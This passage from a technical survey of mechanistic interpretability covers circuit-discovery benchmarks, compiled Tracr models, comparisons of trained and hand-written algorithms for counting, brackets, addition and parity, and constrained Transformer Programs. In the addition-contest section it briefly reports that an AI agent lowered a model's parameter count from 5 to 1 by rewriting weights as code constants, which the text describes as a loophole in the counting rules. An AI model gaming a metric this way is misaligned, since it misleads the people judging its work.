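Hanna and colleagues found that, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those found with plain attribution patching. They also showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a published one and still be unfaithful, so overlap is a poor substitute for testing the circuit itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching's linear estimate.

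### Putting a known circuit into realistic weights

Results on Tracr models may not carry over to trained ones, because compiled models have mostly zero weights and no superposition. Compressing them, as Lindner and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, since components that were entirely zero stay that way. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix across models for the fraction-of-"x" task. The KL divergence between the compiled model and an ordinarily trained one was 6.87, compared with 0.16 between a model trained with their own method and the ordinarily trained one.

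Their method, strict interchange intervention training, starts with a compiled model $P$ and a new Transformer $N$ with random weights. They assign each head or MLP that the program uses to a component in the same layer of $N$, and give $N$ extra heads that should play no part. They then train $N$ to respond to interventions as the program does, using two main losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(P_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

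Both losses use interchange interventions, with $b$ as the main input and $s$ as the source of the replacement. In the first loss, $V$ is a component of the program and $\Pi(V)$ is its counterpart in the new model. The program and the model should give the same output when these components are replaced. In the second, $U$ is a component outside the circuit, and the model should still give the correct answer $y_b$ when $U$ is replaced. The function $\ell$ measures the error. A third loss trains the model to give correct answers without any intervention.

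The first loss comes from an earlier method and is not enough by itself. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the component assigned to it computes $3x$. Two other components compute $x$ and $-x$, which cancel out. With $b = 1$ and $s = 5$, replacing the assigned component's output on $b$ with its output on $s$ gives 17 in both the program and the network, so the first loss is zero. But doing the same to the component that computes $x$ changes the network's answer from 5 to 9. The second loss penalises this change, because that component should not affect the answer.

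Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 86 models in their collection, InterpBench, until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs for tasks such as detecting spam from keywords or removing repeated tokens. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs. The remaining model implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, with three steps in place of the seven classes of heads in GPT-2 small.

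In the 16 Tracr-based models that were evaluated in detail, replacing any one component outside the circuit with its value on another input changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Models trained without the strictness loss often failed this test.

Other interventions gave less clear results. Setting components outside the circuit to zero, known as zero ablation, affected eight of the 16 models. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. The strictness loss allows such components to add a constant, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

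Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once also caused errors, with accuracy on the tasks with categorical answers ranging from 63% to 100%. The strictness loss had tested these components one at a time, so it did not rule out combined effects. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of the outside components together, to stop some from acting as backups for others.

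### How the methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC against four other methods on the 16 models. The two versions of subnetwork probing use gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep, with a penalty for large circuits. The last column shows how often ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model would beat the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, counting ties as half.

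| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 54% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

ACDC clearly outperformed the node version of subnetwork probing. Earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown either method to be better. The difference between ACDC and integrated gradients was not statistically significant, but with only 16 models, this doesn't show that they are equally good.

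The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Training until every intervention test succeeded left very small gradients, which would put plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Ordinary models may not have such small gradients. The benchmark models are also small, and each does only one task, so they can't be used to test whether a method can separate circuits that share the same components. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard.

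### Later benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on four language models and one model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, which they trained in the same way as InterpBench. For the language models, they could measure only faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

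where $m$ is the difference in logits between two possible answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. They calculated $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and measured how far the resulting curve was from 1. A score of 0 is best. All the results below are for indirect object identification.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
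|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit, where the gradient methods, which only approximate exact patching, did much better. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the gap. Unlike ACDC, this version of exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact. Mueller and colleagues also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together, as in the "$x$ or $y$" example.

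Integrated gradients had the best average performance across the language-model tasks. Plain attribution patching also did well on the known circuit, though it did poorly on InterpBench. But this comparison used a single model and did not include ACDC, so it doesn't settle which leading method is best. In a later competition based on the benchmark, some of the most effective approaches combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

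The benchmark also tests whether a language model uses the variables of a proposed program. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its carry with the value from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change its answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, the most successful method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% of the time in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues got much better results, up to 100% at the best layer, for a variable that stores the answer to a multiple-choice question. Without a known program to check against, we can't tell from these results whether the models add numbers in some other way or the methods failed to find the carry.

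### Splitting the weights instead of the graph

The methods so far treat heads and MLPs as indivisible. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that identified the known mechanisms in toy models better than an earlier method did and also worked on slightly larger models.

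In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs applied this approach to a toy induction model. A special token appears twice in each sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. They designed the task so that the model can solve it only by moving information from the special token to the one after it, and from there to the end of the sequence. The task therefore determines the main steps, although the weights were learned in training.

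They compared the recovered circuit with the original model because matching outputs would not be enough. If a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can turn its unused components into a new, possibly simpler circuit for the same task. The result would look like a successful explanation but describe a different model. One of their losses is computed with only some layers replaced by their decomposed versions, so the new components have to work with the original weights in the other layers.

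*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests a more scalable form of decomposition on behaviours that researchers already understand. To find induction components, for example, it repeats a sequence of 60 random tokens and looks for components that are active on the second copy but not the first. This test shows that a component is involved in induction, but not that the decomposition has found the whole mechanism.

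### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect search method can't identify the true circuit if several circuits pass the test. In the "$x$ or $y$" example, a circuit with $x$, one with $y$ and one with both all reproduce the output. Méloux and colleagues found about 45,500 explanations for a small XOR network, counting every consistent interpretation of each perfect circuit.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count for networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. They also started with candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

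These figures overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons is counted as two explanations. But Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used most of the network, so the true number of circuits is higher. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one.

They found the same problem in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. All of these networks were MLPs, so the results don't show how many explanations a Transformer language model would have.

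One response is to accept any explanation that helps researchers predict and control the model. This may be enough for practical purposes, but it doesn't establish which program the model contains. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving components out. Their own circuit test ran each circuit as a separate network, so it could not show whether the full network relied on the parts they had removed. InterpBench's strictness loss addresses this problem during training by minimizing the effect of parts outside the circuit on the model's output. Applying it to a model that has already been trained would change that model.

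### Comparing models without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two models use the same algorithm, so they don't have to choose among explanations. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 variants of each of their six permutation-checking programs. They make variants of an ordinary model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.

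Each round of their activation test makes two comparisons, one for each model. If variants of the same model are closer to each other than to the other model in $s$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always closer ($s/n = 2$) and 1 if they are closer only half the time. If they are closer 13 times in 10 rounds, for example, the score is 0.7.

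Sun and Toneva applied the test to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit analyses agree, having found that GPT-2 small and medium used the same circuit and the Pythia models shared a different one. If the test is right, researchers could study the algorithm in a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a much larger one. In two cases, a GPT-2 model and one of the smaller Pythia models were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

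The test still partly depends on finding circuits. For an ordinary model, it needs a circuit to determine which components are safe to alter, and if that circuit is wrong, the variants may no longer use the original algorithm. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's general next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its method for labelling parts of speech, although the two tasks are different. The score was higher for closing brackets and the punctuation at the end of sentences, which suggests that it measures a degree of similarity.

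## Learned and hand-written solutions to the same task compared

For a handful of tasks, researchers have both a hand-written program and a trained model, so they can compare the two directly. It is easy to check whether the outputs agree. Whether the two also share an algorithm, intermediate variables or weights varies by task, and can depend on details such as the width of one layer or the presence of a start token.

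### Attention patterns in models trained on RASP tasks

For each of their eight RASP tasks, Weiss and colleagues also judged by eye whether the trained models' attention patterns looked like the program's.

| Task | Best accuracy | Attention like the program's? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.99% | Partly |
| Count each token's occurrences, with a start token | 100% | Yes |
| The same, without a start token | 99.97% | No |
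| Count the tokens that are equally frequent | 99.58% | No |
| Sort | 99.96% | No |
| List tokens from most to least frequent | 95.99% | No |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.67% | No |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.85% | No |

The learned and hand-written solutions clearly match only on counting with a start token. The program uses a single head that attends to the start token and to every copy of the current token, and the trained model learned this pattern from correct answers alone. The two agree in their outputs and in the main step of the algorithm. The attention pattern doesn't show how the MLP turns the head's output into a count, so the comparison provides less evidence about the variables and none about the weights.

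For sequence reversal, the trained model's method only partly matched the hand-written program's. To reverse "abcde", position $i$ has to copy from position $n-1-i$, which requires the length $n$. The program computes the length in its first layer by attending equally to all positions, and its second layer copies from the mirrored position. The trained model's second layer also copied from the mirrored position, but its first layer favoured the last position. A head that finds the last position could copy its index, $n-1$, which is the number the second layer needs. If it did this, the program and the model share an intermediate variable but compute it differently.

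Penalizing attention that differed from the program's had worked for counting equally frequent tokens, and it also worked for sorting and for listing tokens by frequency. The models for these two tasks both exceeded 99% accuracy. The result for listing by frequency is more informative because the best model trained on answers alone had reached only 95.99%. A Transformer could therefore run a more accurate program than the one ordinary training had found.

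### Two ways to count

*Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) gives an explanation for why a start token would make a trained model resemble the program. It studies the same task, counting how often each token occurs, and distinguishes two algorithms. In relation-based counting, which the RASP program also uses, a head compares the current token with every other token and collects a signal from the matches. In inventory-based counting, the MLP keeps track of each token in the vocabulary separately.

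The softmax makes relation-based counting difficult because attention weights add up to 1. Suppose every token carries a marker with the value 1, and a head attends only to matching tokens. In "abac", the head splits its attention equally between the two "a"s when it is at an "a", and puts it all on one token when it is at the "b". The average marker is 1 in both cases, so the average doesn't depend on the number of matches. A start token without the marker solves the problem, as in Tracr's counting head, because its share of the attention does depend on that number.

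The best model with a start token and only two hidden neurons in its MLP used relation-based counting and reached 99.9% accuracy on sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32. Models without a start token did badly when the MLP had a single hidden neuron. Their heads still gave more attention to matching tokens than to others, much as the program's selector does, so this attention pattern doesn't show that a model can do the task.

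Inventory-based counting needs no start token, but it needs at least as many hidden neurons as there are tokens in the vocabulary. One way to build it is to have a head attend equally to all positions, so that its output contains the fraction $f_t$ of the input made up by each token $t$. With $x$ for the current token, the neuron for token $t$ then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_t + [x = t] - 1),$$

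where the bracket is 1 if the current token is $t$ and 0 otherwise. Only the current token's neuron can be active. At an "a" in "abac", the neuron for "a" gives $1/2 + 1 - 1 = 1/2$, and the neuron for "b" gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1/4 - 1) = 0$. Multiplying by the length of 4 gives a count of 2.

Both methods produce correct counts, but the attention output in relation-based counting holds information about only the current token's count, while in inventory-based counting it holds the frequency of every token. The one-layer sorting models that Weiss and colleagues trained also seem to have used an inventory, because a sorted list follows directly from the counts. An inventory is practical for a small test vocabulary of 32 tokens, but a typical language model's vocabulary would require 50,000 neurons, so a general-purpose program would avoid this solution.

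### A compiled program under compression

The comparison can also start from the program's side. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models with gradient descent and checked whether the result still ran the original program. They used one matrix $W$ to map the residual stream from its original $D$ dimensions down to $d$ whenever a layer adds to it, and the transpose of $W$ to map it back up whenever a layer takes input from it. They trained only $W$ and kept all the other weights fixed, with the loss

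$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures errors in the final output, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and compressed models. The second term penalises differences between the compressed model's intermediate results and the program's, so the setup strongly favours keeping the same computation.

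For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Lindner and colleagues reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the input dimension for "x" and the program's two variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept their own dimensions. `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" shared part of their space because they carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the program doesn't need to distinguish these tokens. The position variables had overlapping directions, as research on superposition would predict, since only one is active at a time. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the needed variables from the unneeded ones in this way.

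Sorting gave a less faithful result. The program for lists without repeated numbers counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives its position in the sorted list. For 5, 2, 9, the target positions are 1, 0 and 2, counting from 0. A second attention layer moves each number to its target position. The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model.

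Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, so that position 2 is (0, 0, 1), while the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single dimension. The two models produce the same outputs and probably use the same broad algorithm, but the different encoding makes the compiler's labels unreliable as ground truth for the compressed model. Gradient descent changed the encoding even though it could adjust only one matrix, so the encodings in fully trained models may also differ from compiled ones.

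Compression did not change the layers' own weights, and Gupta and colleagues' histograms showed that such compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Compression makes a compiled model resemble a trained one mainly in how it stores its variables.

### Brackets

To check brackets, a model must track how many are open and, if there are several types, which type must close next. In Weiss and colleagues' version of the task, the model labels every prefix of the input as balanced, unfinished but still possible to complete, or impossible to complete. The trained models did this almost perfectly without the hand-written program's attention patterns. Even with one layer fewer than the program needed, they averaged 96.9% accuracy on one type of bracket and 98.8% on two.

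A mismatch in attention is not surprising for this task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that models with many different attention patterns can solve bracket languages of limited depth. A single layer's pattern can even be nearly random while the model still answers correctly. They also found that ordinary training produced very different solutions. One layer's attention pattern is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a model uses, whether or not the pattern looks like a program's.

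*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares the two kinds of solution in more detail. Jordan McCann trained a two-layer Transformer with 104,448 parameters on sequences with three types of bracket. At each position the model had to name the current token, give the number of open brackets, and say whether the sequence had broken the rules so far. A specification that McCann had written by hand used 3 attention heads and 15 MLP neurons, while the trained model had 8 heads and 512 neurons. A search with ACDC kept six of the trained model's heads. Two heads carried weaker copies of information that other heads already supplied, but no neuron was obviously idle.

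The trained model's algorithm, as McCann describes it, is closer to a program than one would expect from these numbers. One head averages a value that is 1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones. For two opening brackets, a closing one and another opening one, the values are 1, 1, −1 and 1, and the running averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying each average by its position gives the number of open brackets: 1, 2, 1 and 2. Another head averages an error signal over all the positions so far, and any result above zero means that an error has occurred. One of Weiss and colleagues' RASP programs for brackets uses both steps.

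The study has serious weaknesses as a comparison between a program and a trained model. McCann never compiled the written specification, because Tracr was not available on the computer used, so the study does not show that 3 heads and 15 neurons would have been enough. The replacement specification was the trained model itself, with the normalisation folded into its weights and labels attached to its parts. Its weights therefore match the trained model's perfectly by construction, and McCann acknowledges that the tests of causal effects also pass automatically. The one meaningful test compared the model's output probabilities with the correct answers. The average KL divergence was 0.000174, above the limit of 0.0001 that McCann had set in advance.

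Other parts of the account are also doubtful. McCann classed neurons as active by the size of their weights, but the same study found two heads with large weights that had no measurable effect on the model, so the count of active neurons may be too high. The stated rule for matching types must also be incomplete. It compares a closing bracket with the nearest opening bracket of its own type, so it would accept "( [ )" even though the square bracket is still open.

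The same study offers better evidence on how much trained models differ. McCann trained four more models that shared the first one's input and output weights, then used the effect of ablating each component in the first model to predict the effects in the others. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. If a component's importance varies this much between seeds, a program that closely describes the components of one model will fit those of another less well.

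### Adding ten-digit numbers

At school, people learn to add from right to left, applying the same rule to each pair of digits: add them and the carry, write down the last digit and pass on any new carry. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer Transformer trained on addition mostly gave the same answers as this method but computed them differently. It divided the problem into parallel streams for individual digits and used different algorithms for different digit positions. It also had a high loss in one rare situation, which their analysis explained.

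In AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos runs, entrants try to build the smallest Transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. In one category they set the weights directly, and in the other they must train the model with a general learning algorithm that would work with any model and dataset. The contest began with two coding agents that trained models of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the board had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, both with 100% accuracy.

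Smaller models exist outside that list. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters that answered all 10,010 test problems correctly. *TinyAdder*, a hand-made model, has 9 parameters, although by its own description it pushes the rules. In October 2026, Ganesan reported a 5-parameter model in *Infinity Machine* (2026) and submitted it to the board. An AI agent designed the model in eight minutes without training it, and it also answered all 10,010 problems correctly.

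These counts depend heavily on the rules. AdderBoard counts a number once even if it appears in several places, and it doesn't count fixed sinusoidal position encodings. The count is therefore the number of independent values needed to specify the weights, and a 10-parameter model can have many more than ten entries in its matrices. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest, where frozen parameters and most other stored numbers also count. The 57-parameter model has ten numbers that its designers fixed before training, so its parameter count could be higher under those rules.

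The rules for counting parameters can also have loopholes. After the 5-parameter design, one of Ganesan's agents reduced the count to 1 by rewriting four of the weights as constants in the program code. Under stricter counting, the total was 5 again. Ganesan lists the previous record as 6 by a disputed count and 10 by a strict one.

The 5-parameter model generates the answer from the last digit to the first. One head finds the two digits to add, and the other works out whether there is a carry. If $s$ is the sum of the previous pair of digits and $o$ is the digit the model wrote for them, then $s - o$ is 9 or 10 when there is a carry, and 0 or −1 when there is not. In 57 + 68, the last digits add up to 15 and the model writes 5, so $s - o = 10$ and the tens get a carry. The tens add up to 11 without the carry, and the model writes 2, so $s - o = 9$ and the hundreds get a carry too. The carry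 head computes $(s-o)/3$, and a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, acts as a threshold at 1.5.

To choose a digit $k$ when the current digits are $a$ and $b$ and the carry is $c$, the model uses the score

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a + b + c - k)\right).$$

For the tens in the example, $a + b + c = 12$. The score is 1 for $k = 2$ and 0.81 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. The score has the same form as the output of the clock algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' trained model, with 10 in place of 113. But the hand-made model adds the digits before taking the cosine, so it doesn't need to multiply sines and cosines as the trained model does.

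The 57-parameter trained adder has a similar overall design but differs in most of the details:

| | Hand-made, 5 parameters | Trained, 57 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | One layer, two heads | One layer, one head |
| Digits | Spaced at 36°, all the way round a circle | Spaced at about 7.7°, on an arc of 69° |
| Positions | Fixed waves that repeat every 11 tokens | A fixed spiral that turns once every 10 digits |
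| Carry | One threshold | Two hidden neurons |

On the trained model's short arc, a sum past 9 doesn't wrap round to 0 as it does on a full circle, so the model must correct for it in some other way. Zarechnev and Claude describe the carries inconsistently. In one place they describe a circuit that predicts a carry from the input digits, and in another they write that the 57-parameter model passes carries through its own earlier outputs. The second method would resemble the hand-made model's.

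Even a close resemblance would be hard to interpret, because the trained model's architecture was partly modelled on hand-coded solutions. The rotation that makes its queries differ from its keys comes from a hand-coded 40-parameter model. Other restrictions came from inspecting larger trained models. When two sets of weights had become nearly equal, or a dimension was no longer used, Zarechnev and Claude made the weights identical or removed the dimension in the next version. The same matrix is now used for the attention values, the second layer of the MLP, and the output projection. People and their coding assistants had therefore already made many of the choices a programmer would make, and training determined the rest.

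Success also depended on the mix of training examples, so an architecture that can represent the solution may still fail to learn it. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, almost never occur in random problems. With a modest share of carry-heavy examples, about one in ten training runs of a 75-parameter model succeeded. After Zarechnev and Claude increased that share and phased it out on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded.

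Zarechnev and Claude compared their model with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and attributed the difference to having to discover the solution through training. The trained model is 5.7 to 11.4 times as large as the later records. This ratio will keep changing as people find better designs, so it doesn't measure a fixed limit on training. Some hand-coded models also rely on extreme values that training would be unlikely to reach. The ones with 33 and 36 parameters need 64-bit numbers, as does the multiplication model in Mehta and colleagues' study.

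### Parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The gap between learned and hand-written solutions to this task is not one of size. A short program can average the bits, multiply by the length to get the number of 1s, and check whether that number is odd. For 1 0 1 1, the average is 3/4, and multiplying by 4 gives 3, which is odd. One attention head can do the averaging, and an MLP can do the multiplication and the check for sequences up to any fixed length.

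Shaw and colleagues (2024) studied parity with *ALTA*, a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. They compiled a parity program into Transformer weights, but training a Transformer end to end on only inputs and correct answers did not find it. The architecture can therefore represent a solution, and the failure came from training.

A likely reason is that parity has no intermediate step that lowers the loss. If the bits are random, a method that ignores even one of them is right only half the time, because that bit decides the answer. Edelman and colleagues' models, by contrast, could lower their loss by learning how common each token was before they learned to count successors.

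## Models constrained during training so that they can be read as programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces the Transformer Program, a Transformer restricted so that whatever it learns corresponds to a program. Ordinary training produces weights that are hard to read, and a compiler produces a readable model only if someone writes the program first.

### How a Transformer Program works

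Every variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, as in Tracr's models. The stream starts with two variables, the token and the position. Each component then appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to existing dimensions.

An attention head uses three variables, one each for the queries, keys and values. A rule pairs each query value with exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. If no position matches, it copies from the first token. RASP's `select` lets one query match many keys, so it can easily express conditions such as "less than" that are hard to express here. A second type of head counts matching positions instead of copying, and each MLP is a lookup table with two input variables.

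At the end, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up learned weights for the variables and picks the answer with the highest total. These weights are real numbers, so this last step is not discrete.

Training has to choose each head's variables and its matching rule. If every variable has 10 possible values, a single head has $10^{10}$ possible rules. Gradient descent can't jump from one rule to another, so the model starts with a mixture of all the options. If the options for one choice have learned scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the weight on option $i$ is

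$$y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. Without the noise, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at the starting temperature of 3. The temperature falls to 0.01 by the end of training, when the first option would get practically all the weight. Friedman and colleagues then keep only the top option for each choice and convert the model into Python, with each head's rule as a list of if-statements. The Python program gives the same outputs as the discrete model.

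### An induction program found by training

One of the tasks was a simple form of induction. The input alternates between letters and numbers, drawn from a set of four each, and ends with a letter. The model has to give the number that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. The model had two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and its inputs were at most ten tokens long.

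The best of five training runs got every test example right, and its program was the two-step induction circuit. On the input b3c4a3c, it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| Copied by the first head | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The second head matches the final c with the c stored at position 4 and copies the 4. If a letter occurs several times, the head uses the nearest match, so it avoids the averaging problem of the two-line RASP program.

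The design also allowed the version of induction that uses Q-composition, because position is one of the variables. The constraints therefore did not force the model to learn the standard circuit, although two layers with one head each left few alternatives.

The program also contains an error that a programmer would be unlikely to make. The first head's rule is a table of absolute positions, and its entry for position 9 points to position 0 instead of 8. Position 9 is the last one, so no later position can use what the head stores there, and the training loss did not penalize the error. As in a compiled model, the table also prevents the program from handling longer inputs.

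### Accuracy on harder tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven tasks from the RASP paper and measured the share of correct output tokens. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 such models on these tasks and two kinds of addition, and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best models from each study, with the length of Friedman and colleagues' programs after they removed unnecessary code.

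| Task | Lines of code | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 160 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 635 | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the input | 713 | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Count the tokens that are equally frequent | 423 | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
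| Check brackets of one type | 892 | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 733 | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| List tokens from most to least frequent | 666 | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |

The tasks are small, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for brackets and 8 for the rest. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, the constrained models' accuracy fell on most tasks. Standard Transformers also got worse, but in the hardest setting their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher than the constrained models'.

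A program could get a perfect test score and still contain an error. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs got every sampled example right, but when the input was seven copies of the number 4, it answered six at every position. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for seven because no training example had a count that high. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs.

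Transformer Programs were more competitive on language tasks. At finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the best one scored 76.1 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, compared with 70.5 for a standard Transformer. At classifying questions by topic, the best Transformer Program scored 85.6% and the standard Transformer 88.6%. But some of these tasks require little more than recognising individual words. A baseline that ignored word order was about as good as either model at judging whether film reviews were positive.

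### Readable code and understandable programs

Python code is easier to trace than a matrix of weights, but tracing it doesn't always reveal an algorithm. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found that, unlike the RASP version, it combined many rules of thumb. At early positions in the output, for example, one head checked whether the input contained a 1 and, if so, made 1 a more likely answer. At later positions, it did the same with 4.

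Lee and colleagues had more trouble with programs that list tokens by frequency. The two they examined had more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 attention and MLP components each. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. They traced the second output to these scores:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct count of the 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
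| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count was right, but the classifier used it in a way that favoured the wrong answer. This explains one error but not how the program ranks tokens in general, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm. A constrained model therefore always contains a literal program, though a person may not recognise it as a method.

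### Later discrete designs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed how the mixtures turn into discrete choices and made the attention heads more flexible. Their programs were shorter on every task they tested. Accuracy at counting equally frequent tokens rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, but Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.40% with the original design, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. When Lee and colleagues applied these changes to the task of listing tokens by frequency, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

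In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) replace categories with ordinary numbers. Each head in their Discrete Transformer learns to copy one number from one position, and each small MLP computes one number from two others. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying from the previous position. They then describe each MLP using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

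One task was to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With $x$ for the current bit and $y$ for the previous one, the extracted code simplifies to

$$x + y - 2xy,$$

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20. The worst result was 2%, on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. The design is also poorly suited to tasks that combine information from many positions, since the number of layers may have to grow with the input.

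Zhang and colleagues also changed the constraints to see whether the program would change. To find the larger of two numbers, the model normally used an MLP to compute $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. Without MLPs, it learned a head that attends to the larger number and copies it. In a simulation of a spring, the usual program was

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs from the model, it instead learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, which follows from applying the first formula twice. Both programs are correct, so which one the model learns depends on the designers' choices as well as the task.

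A model can also be readable because it is tiny. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer model with a two-dimensional residual stream so that they could follow its computation on ordinary plots.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

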